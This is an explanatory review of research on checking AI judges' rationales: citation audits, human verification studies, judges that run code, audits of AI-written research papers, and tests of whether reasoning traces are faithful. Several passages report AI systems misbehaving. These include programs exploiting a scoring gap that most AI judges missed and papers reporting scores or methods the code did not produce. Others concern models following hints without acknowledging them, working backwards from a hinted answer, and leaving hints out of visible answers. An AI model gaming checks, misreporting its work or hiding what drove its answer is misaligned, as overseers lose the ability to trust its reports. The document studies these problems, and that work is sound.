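The rows are not directly comparable, and stricter definitions account for some of the differences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. Onweller and colleagues' software also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some sentences may have failed because they were checked against a source that was never meant to support them. Models released since these audits may do better.

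In Onweller and colleagues' audit, more than 80% of the pages cited by the models from the three large companies were on the right topic, but they often did not support the claims they were cited for. A reader who checks only that a linked page is about the right subject would miss most unsupported claims.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. At every setting, the links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different sources when they have to combine many sources.

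Hirsch and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one system, snippets copied from a single document had a mistake rate of 3.8%, compared with 62.0% for summaries that combined several documents. When the researchers gave the agent that writes the final report the snippets instead of another agent's notes, the share of cited sources that were relevant rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The second gain is uncertain because the standard errors are about 4 points. Report quality stayed about the same. These results favour having AI judges quote the document directly rather than cite a summary of it.

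### Does the rest of the document contradict it?

The full sentence in the fictional trial report is "Few participants withdrew except in the treatment arm." The judge's quotation is genuine and supports part of the claim, but it is misleading because it omits the words that matter for the rating.

Many documents contain evidence on both sides of a judgment, so one judge could support "low risk" and another "high risk", each with a genuine and relevant quotation. Both rationales would pass a check that the quotation exists and supports the rating. A reader could tell which rating is better only by looking at the text that a judge left out.

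Showing the whole sentence around a quotation takes almost no effort and would expose the problem in the trial example. Showing the whole paragraph exposes more problems, but neither is enough if the contradiction is in a table ten pages later that lists 18 withdrawals in one arm and 6 in the other.

Hirsch and colleagues automated one version of this check by giving a model the entire source document and asking whether the document supported the whole snippet. "Few participants withdrew" should fail, since the full report contradicts it for one arm. In their test, 3.8% of 189 snippets from one system and 6.4% of 110 from another failed because they lacked necessary context. Those snippets came from agents collecting material for a report. A judge that looks for quotations after giving a verdict may produce misleading ones more often. Hirsch and colleagues' comparison with human labels didn't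 cover this test, so its error rate is unknown.

Another option is to search for evidence against the verdict. The developer can run the retriever again with the opposite claim, such as "unequal dropout between arms", or ask a second model to quote the strongest passage against the rating. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that AI research reports should link every key claim to specific evidence, and that the system should report contradictions instead of glossing over them. The reader can check a counter-quotation as easily as any other quotation, and one good counter-quotation may be enough to reject the rationale. If the search finds nothing, the verdict gains some support, depending on how thorough the search was.

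### Do judges highlight what people highlight?

A judge could also reduce the risk of omission by marking all the relevant text in a document, not just one helpful sentence. Saha and Mitra (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Fine Grained Evaluation of LLMs-as-Judges*. They used Wikipedia articles from INEX, a series of search-engine evaluations. In 2009 and 2010, human assessors had highlighted all and only the text in each article that was relevant to a search query. Saha and Mitra gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini the same task, with six worked examples in the prompt. The test covered 120 queries and 10,329 pairs of a query and a relevant article.

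They measured the overlap using precision, the share of the model's highlighted text that the humans had also highlighted, and recall, the share of the humans' highlighted text that the model found. If the humans highlighted 200 words and the model highlighted 300, with 150 words in common, precision is 50% and recall is 75%.

Averaged over all pairs, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 53–62% and a recall of 67–84%, depending on the collection and the worked examples. Llama had a precision of 46–56% and a recall of 60–71%. High recall can result from highlighting too much, since highlighting the whole article gives a recall of 100%. With the examples that suited it best, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in about 81% of the 2009 cases and 70% of the 2010 cases, which is too much to save the reader much time.

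Precision tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant or when the relevant text was scattered. On the 2009 articles, with one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 62% when the relevant text formed a single block and 50% when it was in several places. Information about dropout is often scattered across a flow diagram, a results table and the discussion.

The two models are small, and newer ones may highlight better. In preliminary tests, though, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek reasoning model also often failed to mark the exact passages, and their consistency declined as documents grew longer. A larger limitation is that Saha and Mitra tested highlighting only on relevant articles, so their results don't show what a judge highlights when its verdict is wrong. That information is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio for such highlights. Wrong verdicts were common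 in a separate task on judging relevance, where Llama accepted 52–70% of the irrelevant articles.

### Citations that readers do not open

These checks only work if a person or program carries them out. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when citations are merely present. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and were at most three sentences long. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were the top results of a web search for the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions.

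Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust in answers even when the citations were random, though random citations raised it less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. A random link is equally likely to appear beside a right answer and a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not affect trust. Even the valid links played no part in producing the answers, because the search took place afterwards.

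Participants checked the citations in about 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so they may not have read the page itself. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered trust. They chose when to check, and may have been more likely to do so when they already doubted an answer.

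The claim about random citations also needs care, because Ding and colleagues describe a direct comparison between random citations and none only for checked answers. Average trust was 7.55 for checked answers with random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random citations thus seem to have lost their advantage among people who looked at them, but few answers were checked.

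### Full document, retrieved passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested which kind of support helps people who do look. They recruited 162 people in the United States online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 54. Participants read tables of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, they judged whether five answers were correct: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

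About 30% of the answers were wrong. The model's own answers were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had it write plausible false ones and edited them to match the true ones in format and detail. For one article, the correct location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada.

One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw three paragraphs that BM25 selected using the answer and the name of its field as the query. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two groups could not open the article.

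The upper half of the table below gives the study's results. The lower half gives figures calculated from those results, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full document | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
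| *Right answers accepted (arithmetic)* | 90.9% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| *Wrong answers accepted (arithmetic)* | 26.3% | 19.3% | 59.5% |
| *Likelihood ratio of acceptance (arithmetic)* | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The calculation works as follows. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

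Subtracting the second line from the first gives b = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 0.595. The likelihood ratio is a / b.

Irons and colleagues also measured accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and the group with explanations did significantly worse than both other groups. This matches the calculation, in which people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full document, 81% with the passages and 40% with the explanations.

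These differences barely affected overall accuracy, and the small gap between the groups was not statistically significant. People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for many of the wrong ones they missed. People with passages caught more of the wrong answers but rejected about 16% of the right ones. Which group does best overall depends on the share of wrong answers. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with the document, 82% with the passages and 69% with the explanations. If only 5% had been wrong, the explanations would have come out best, at 95%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a review procedure meant to catch errors.

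The likelihood ratios avoid this problem. An answer had a 70% chance of being right before anyone looked at it. Once a participant had accepted it, the chance rose to about 89% with the full document, 91% with the passages and 79% with the explanation.

Participants had little sense of the difference, as all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments (4.1 or 4.2 out of 5). The explanation group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7) than the document group (4.1) or the passage group (4.3) did. But they didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their own material.

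Irons and colleagues then analyzed short answers, such as a location, separately from lists or summaries, such as the main finding. The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers. On lists and summaries, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A risk-of-bias rating resembles a list or summary because it draws on several parts of a report. The analysis was exploratory, so this pattern needs confirmation.

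The study has several limits as evidence about AI judges. Its participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and specialists who know how trial reports are organised might do better with any kind of support. The researchers planted the errors, and a judge's natural errors may be easier or harder to spot. The analysis also left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people ignored about 90% of the links in the cited answers, so outside a study people may not read a passage that could expose an error.

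The study's prompt told the model to justify the answer, although the model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had written both the answers and the explanations. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept its conclusion, so the result may overstate the harm from honestly labelled explanations. The instruction to justify a given answer is more realistic than the label, because a judge that writes its rationale after its verdict does much the same thing. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a decision, or that give the case for and against.

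## Citing data points and showing generated code

A rationale can also cite numbers from a dataset, or show a program and its result. These differ from prose because the reader can look up the number and rerun the program. If the program returns 12% again, the reader need not trust the model's arithmetic. Models often make mistakes when they calculate in prose, so developers have had them write programs for a computer to run since program-of-thoughts prompting appeared in 2022. This helps only if a computer ran the program, since a model can also make up the output.

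### From the data file to the verdict

Suppose the judge of the fictional trial had a data file with one row per participant. Its claim about dropout then rests on a chain, and each link needs its own check:

| Link | In the trial example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One row for each of 200 participants | Compare some rows with the original records |
| Selection | All 200 rows, both arms together | Print which rows and columns the code used and how many it left out |
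| Calculation | 24 / 200 | Read the code, or calculate the result in another way |
| Output | 12% | Run the code again on the same data |
| Sentence | "Dropout was small and balanced" | Compare each part of the sentence with the output |

The code runs without errors and correctly computes 24/200 as 12%, but it pools the two arms. Dropout was 18% in the treatment arm and 6% in the control arm, so "balanced" is false. The code would have returned 12% whether 12 people had left each arm or all 24 had left the same one, so it could not show whether dropout was balanced. A reader can test any cited result by asking whether it would have been different if the claim were false.

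Running the generated code confirms the result of a calculation, but not that it was the right calculation to use. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) makes the same point about the steps where generated code combines tables and summarises rows. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) adds that generated code can use an inappropriate variable and still run successfully. It recommends keeping a record for every important conclusion in a report, including the quantity the code computed and the outcome of any check.

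The data file may also be wrong. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) notes that checking an AI's analysis in that field can mean going back to the tissue images the data came from. If a judge extracts its numbers from a text, the reader has to check the extraction too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin and Zeighami, 2026) studies how to trace such answers to their source. It reports that GPT-4o identified the source text behind an answer with 65% to 79% accuracy, so the reader also has to check any source the model points to.

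### Errors that a rerun can miss

Generated code can select the wrong rows or count the wrong unit. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) includes real examples of both from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about data. Asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the tool missed those listed under the brand "Nivea Men". Asked how many items bought in November had been returned, it added up the quantities when the question was about distinct products. Printing the brands in the data would expose the first mistake, and printing the rows behind the total would expose the second.

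Many data tools skip blank cells by default and may give no warning. If the judge of the fictional trial used such a tool to calculate each arm's average pain score at the end of the study, the averages would cover only the 82 people who stayed in the treatment arm and the 94 who stayed in the control arm. If people left because the treatment wasn't helping, the average would make the treatment look better than it was. Printing the number of values beside every average would make the missing data easier to notice.

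The judge's code may also contain hard-coded numbers. If it consists only of the line "24 / 200", it would return 12% for any trial because it never opens the data file. A reader can check for this by changing a few rows in a copy of the file. If the output doesn't change when it should, the code isn't using those rows.

In other cases, the code shown is not the code that produced the result. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written research paper that reported a score of 25.39 when the submitted program scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version of the program that the AI system had tried in a separate experiment. Another program gave different results because a setting outside the code had changed. Rerunning the code catches mismatches like these if the reader compares the new output with the number in the text rather than only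 checking for error messages.

Finally, the text can misdescribe a correct result. One paper in the same audit claimed "sub-millisecond latency" when its own table gave 7.9 milliseconds. Another treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result appeared to be the best.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) shows that rerunning generated code may not reveal errors in a data claim. Four of the ten statements in its experiment on how people check data claims contained planted errors. In two, the code was correct but the statement misreported its result. In the other two, the code left out a necessary data-filtering step. Running the code again would reproduce the original output in all four cases. To find the errors, a reader has to compare the statement with the output or the code with the question.

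### How well people catch the errors

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check an AI's data analyses. The participants saw the AI's steps in plain language, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables the code produced. They knew that the code ran but that the answer might be wrong, and a practice task with an error made them more alert to mistakes. Eight of the ten analyses were faulty.

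Gu and colleagues didn't report how many errors people caught, but they published the sequence of steps in each of the 52 checks. A tally of these sequences gives a rough idea:

| | Faulty analyses | Correct analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 39 | 13 |
| Participant noticed a possible problem | 28 | 6 |
| Participant noticed none | 11 (28%) | 7 (54%) |

If noticing no problem counts as passing, the likelihood ratio is 0.54 / 0.28, or about 1.9. A reader who was 80% confident in an analysis should be about 88% confident after it passes. The estimate is uncertain because the sample was small and most participants did several checks. The possible problems they noticed were also not always the actual errors. Still, participants noticed nothing wrong in more than a quarter of the checks of a faulty analysis, even though they did data analysis at work, had the code and the tables, and expected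 errors.

Participants usually began by following the AI's procedure, and they often turned to the data once they suspected a problem. Using both helped one participant find a mistake in how the AI had handled departure times. The participant wondered why an intermediate table contained flights at all times of day, then looked for the relevant filter in the code. People who didn't know Python could sometimes follow the code by translating it into a language they knew, but several said that not fully understanding it lowered their confidence.

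Reading the procedure first also misled one participant, who used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer to the question about returned items should be. That expectation was wrong in the same way as the AI's answer, so the participant accepted the answer. A reader of a judge's rationale can avoid this by deciding what to calculate before looking at the judge's code. For the trial, anyone who starts from the question "did the arms lose similar shares of people?" will calculate two percentages.

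Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed a column named "2021" contained each hotel's rank in that year. The column only marked whether something applied to the hotel, and two participants spotted the mistake in the explanation. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) developed interfaces based on a similar idea in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. One shows each step's assumptions next to its code and lets the user correct them before the analysis continues. Another shows the assumptions for the whole task first, then an editable plan, and then the code.

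Plain-language steps have helped non-programmers notice simple mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed data analyses written by an AI. Laying out the AI's method in clear steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw, where the AI tried a single price instead of finding the best one within a range. Eight of nine participants noticed it, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study without this formatting. In the group that also saw alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it. That group found the most flaws on several other tasks, but some members thought the alternatives were too technical. With groups this small, two or three people account for much of the difference.

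People may check much less when no researcher has asked them to. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 people who make data visualizations for work check AI output. Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked values, four ran the code, and two read it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with AI assistants and tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions.

*Vibe Visualizing* recommends that software show a second, separately calculated view of the same data so that users can see where the two disagree. It also warns that agreement shows only that the views are consistent. In the trial example, a second program that counted all the withdrawals would confirm the 12%, but a table of withdrawals by arm would quickly reveal the problem, even to a reader who can't read code.

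### Judges that run code

A judge can also run code while it is deciding on its verdict. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to do this. At step k the judge writes some reasoning r_k and a program c_k, and an interpreter I runs the program and returns its output:

o_k = I(c_k)

The reasoning, program and output are then added to the text the judge continues from. The judge gives a verdict after up to three programs. It cannot change the output, o_k, because the interpreter produces it, but it can ignore or misread it.

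One of their examples shows the advantage. The task was to write a letter entirely in capitals that used O at least 40 times. The trained judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in letter A and 60 in letter B, and found that B wasn't entirely in capitals, so it chose A. An untrained judge without code, Qwen3-8B, reported 23 and 20 and said both letters were entirely in capitals. It then stated that B had more Os than A, "20" compared with "23", and chose B.

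The study compared three versions of this model on pairs of responses, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| Test | Reads only | Can run code, no extra training | Trained to use code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers (PPE Correctness) | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Judging programs (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |

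The untrained model scored about the same on the first test when given an interpreter, and worse on the other two. A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on the first test without extra training, but did not improve at judging programs. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of code without special training.

The last column combines the effects of training and running code. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without an interpreter. The judges that could run code did better on reasoning and on following instructions, while those that couldn't did slightly better on chat and safety. This makes sense, because a program can count letters but can't easily measure tact. An earlier study, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), gave a judge tools for checking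 code and mathematics. Xu and colleagues describe its gains as consistent but dependent on the task.

The training reward shows what a program in such a rationale is worth as evidence. It is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × C)

where R_c is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the output has the required format and the code runs without errors within the limit of three programs, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict therefore earns 1 with clean code and 0.1 without it. "Clean" doesn't mean relevant. A program that pools the trial's two arms would count as clean, so this reward can reinforce an irrelevant program before a right verdict, just as rewarding verdicts alone can reinforce false sentences.

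Many AI judges of software only read the code. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, calls this insufficient because the judge doesn't know what happens when the program runs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes earlier research in which smaller or open models often classified incorrect code as correct. Even when a judge correctly identifies bad code, its reasons can be wrong. *Solver to System* (2026) examined the reasons models gave for calling scientific simulation code invalid. An expert found false claims about the code in 4 of 10 justifications by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

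Running the program on a set of tests avoids some of these mistakes, but tests cover only what their designers thought of. Meng and colleagues describe a program that had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more efficiently. The scoring software checked the number of rows and characters but not whether values stayed in the right columns. The program exploited this gap to score 0.697, a result anyone could reproduce by running it again. Five AI judges then read the code for rule-breaking, and only two objected.

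### Numbers in AI-written research papers

The table program comes from the largest audit of its kind discussed here. Meng and colleagues at Google examined 75 papers written by five AI research systems, including ScientistOne, which they had built. The systems worked on five problems in computer engineering, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers. Each system wrote three papers per problem, and all five used the same language model.

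The researchers reran each submitted program and compared its score with the one in the paper. The two scores had to be within 1% of each other, or within three standard deviations if the score varied more than that from run to run. The researchers left one problem out of this check because its score depended on the computer's speed. A language model also compared the paper's description of the method with the code several times, and the majority result counted. Simplifications were acceptable, and a paper failed this comparison only if it described a fundamentally different method.

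| System | Papers whose score held up | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

A number can be reproducible even when the text around it is wrong. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores held up, but two-thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, which was within about 3% of the average from the reruns, just outside the permitted margin. The paper attributed this score to a system called "STAR" with three special techniques, but the code contained none of them. The part of AutoResearchClaw that wrote the paper had no access to the program's logic. An AI judge's explanation can go wrong in the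 same way if a separate model writes it from the result alone.

A system can fail a check without having invented its result. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing, and other scores varied randomly. Sakana's system was designed for a different kind of research, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its method results with those of the other systems.

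ScientistOne's clean record also needs some qualification. The same team designed the system and the audit, and adapted the four rival systems to problems they weren't built for. People confirmed the reported score failures by hand, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed. It missed at least one, a ScientistOne program that used the same column trick as the program described above. Only one of five AI judges objected, so the audit recorded no rule-breaking by ScientistOne.

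ScientistOne differs from its rivals mainly by recording evidence as it writes. It tags each sentence that contains a number with a pointer to a line in the experiment's log, and a program checks that the two numbers agree within 5%. Of 639 numbers in its 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were errors in the check itself, such as comparing "80GB" of memory with an unrelated line. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, another system that keeps such records. In the paper's own audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of XCIENTIST's claims had an unresolved mismatch with the sources, code or experiments behind them. Three other systems had higher rates in every comparison.

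An AI judge could use the same kind of tag to link "12%" in its rationale to the line of output that contains it. But this check covers only numbers. Meng and colleagues found that ScientistOne's weaker papers contained exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which its verifier did not fully catch. "Balanced" would also get past a number check because it is not a number, even if the log contained the correct figures for both arms.

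## Whether the stated reasoning produced the verdict

A reader can check quotations and figures against a source and rerun code, but has no comparable way to check that a judge rated the fictional trial "low risk" because dropout was "small and balanced". Researchers test whether stated reasoning produced an answer by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes. They have mostly done this with exam questions, mathematics and logic problems, where a program can easily detect a changed answer.

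### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes from a prompt to an answer. On one, the relevant information passes from the prompt into the reasoning trace and from there to the answer. The other leads straight from the prompt to the answer and bypasses the trace. A faithful trace requires the route through the text, which Jia and colleagues break down into three conditions. Let x be the prompt, r the reasoning trace and v the verdict:

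- **Sufficiency:** H(v | r) is low. H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the verdict for someone who has only the trace. If the trace leaves "low risk", "some concerns" and "high risk" equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If it leaves only one possibility, the entropy is 0.
- **Completeness:** I(x; v | r) is close to 0. This is conditional mutual information, the amount that the prompt adds to what the trace already reveals about the verdict. If trials from famous hospitals get better ratings than their traces would lead a reader to expect, the traces are incomplete.
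- **Necessity:** changing r changes v. This condition requires an experiment, because a trace can match its verdict perfectly without having influenced it.

The completeness measure cannot exceed the entropy, since I(x; v | r) = H(v | r) − H(v | x, r). A trace that ends with "the rating is therefore low risk" leaves almost no uncertainty about the verdict, so it is sufficient and complete by these formulas, even if the hospital's name influenced every sentence in it. The formulas measure whether the text contains the information that determines the verdict, but not whether it says where that information came from. Barez and colleagues use a stricter version of completeness, which requires the text to state every critical factor.

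### Four tests of a trace

| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a hint | They add a suggested answer to the prompt | How often the trace mentions the hint when the answer switches to it | A switch without a mention proves that the trace left out a cause |
| Cut the reasoning short | They end the trace early and have the model answer | How often the answer stays the same | An unchanged answer proves that the model could reach it without the missing steps |
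| Insert an error | They make one step false and have the model continue | How often the error reaches the answer | A changed answer proves that the model used the written text |
| Alter the decisive factor | They edit the work in the respect that the reasoning calls decisive | Whether the verdict changes as the reasoning implies | An unchanged verdict proves that this factor was not decisive |

The opposite results prove less. If a trace mentions the hint, it may still leave out other factors, and its remaining steps may have had no effect. If an answer survives an inserted error, the model may have used the original step and then found the answer another way, since models can often reach the same answer in several ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model still output 12 after researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about the square root of 144.

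Even if editing a step changes the answer, the step itself may not have mattered. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write itself. The model may then behave unpredictably just because the text is odd. Researchers also need to run each version several times to tell the effect of an edit from chance.

The test of the decisive factor is the easiest to apply to an AI judge. For the fictional trial, a reviewer could edit a copy of the report so that 40 people left the treatment arm instead of 18, adjust the related figures, and run the judge several times on both versions. If "low risk" is as common as before, the rating doesn't depend on dropout in the way the reasoning claims. If "low risk" becomes rarer, dropout matters, though the hospital's name may matter too. The test shows whether the stated reasons predict how the judge will rate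 other work. Jia and colleagues mention a training method based on a similar idea, which rewards reasoning that helps another model predict the answers to altered prompts.

Cutting the reasoning or inserting an error into it is harder for an ordinary user because it requires software that lets the model continue from edited reasoning.

### What models write about hints they have used

Turpin and colleagues made the hint test widely known in 2023. They ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

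These were older models that wrote out reasoning when prompted to. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models that produce a long trace before every answer. It added hints to exam questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one, and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

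Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The written derivation is sufficient, in that anyone who reads it can predict the answer, but it misrepresents where the answer came from.

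*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. One hint only moved that option to the top of the list and rarely led models to choose it. The other five were written hints, and they switched the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 cases.

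Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace relied on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model explained little of the difference. A second method searched for keywords and had three other models decide the unclear cases:

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
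|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a leaked key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by keyword search but the second-lowest by Sonnet's judgment. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor's opinion, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds could therefore be counted by the keyword search and not by Sonnet. Young compared the two methods with each other rather than with human labels, so nobody knows which is more accurate.

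The choice of method also makes it hard to say whether models have improved. Young found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers that followed one, nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning behind about a quarter of these answers did not acknowledge the hint.

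Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend as much on the hint's content as on the model. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that openly rejects bad advice may therefore still fail to disclose advice that it followed successfully.

### The trace and the text that users see

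Many users of an AI judge see only the text that follows the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used keywords to search both texts for signs of the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

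The share of cases where only the trace contained the keywords ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Across 819 cases, the visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never contained the keywords, though 93% of its traces did.

These numbers probably overstate how much the models concealed. The keywords for some hints included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a trace of several thousand tokens without referring to the hint. The prompt also told the models to select one answer, so there was little reason for a short reply to explain the choice. A judge told to explain its grade might disclose more. But the result does show that the lack of any sign of a hint in the visible answer is poor evidence that no hint played a part, since the answer can omit a hint even when the trace plainly states that it was used.

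### What an unmentioned hint proves

Critics of the hint test accept that models often leave hints out of their traces, but dispute that this is enough to call a trace unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this conclusion assumes a model's internal computation can be turned cleanly into a step-by-step story. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

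Another objection is that a trace may influence the answer even if it doesn't mention the biasing feature that influenced the trace. The online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but none of the traces mentioned it. This counts against the simple picture that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. However, the researchers observed the traces without editing them. A biasing feature may change which arguments the model writes down, and those arguments may then determine the answer.

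The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. Better reasoning might remove the hint's effect if the hint acts through the trace, but changing the reasoning won't help if the hint bypasses it. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to reuse a judge. If an author's reputation leads the judge to write a more favorable argument and then give a higher grade, the argument helped produce the grade, but readers still can't tell from it that reputation had an effect.

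The test also provides little information about answers that a hint leaves unchanged. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases. Earlier work had counted these cases as faithful, but many models failed to mention the cue in them too. Leaving out the cue is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness when the answer stays the same than when it changes, because a cue that changed nothing may have had no influence to report. If a model resists hints, researchers also have few changed answers to study.

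Jia and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness without relying on what a trace mentions. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four AI judges found that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Several new measures ranked the models in the same order, including the entropy described above and two measures of how sensitive the answer was to the words of the prompt and of the trace.

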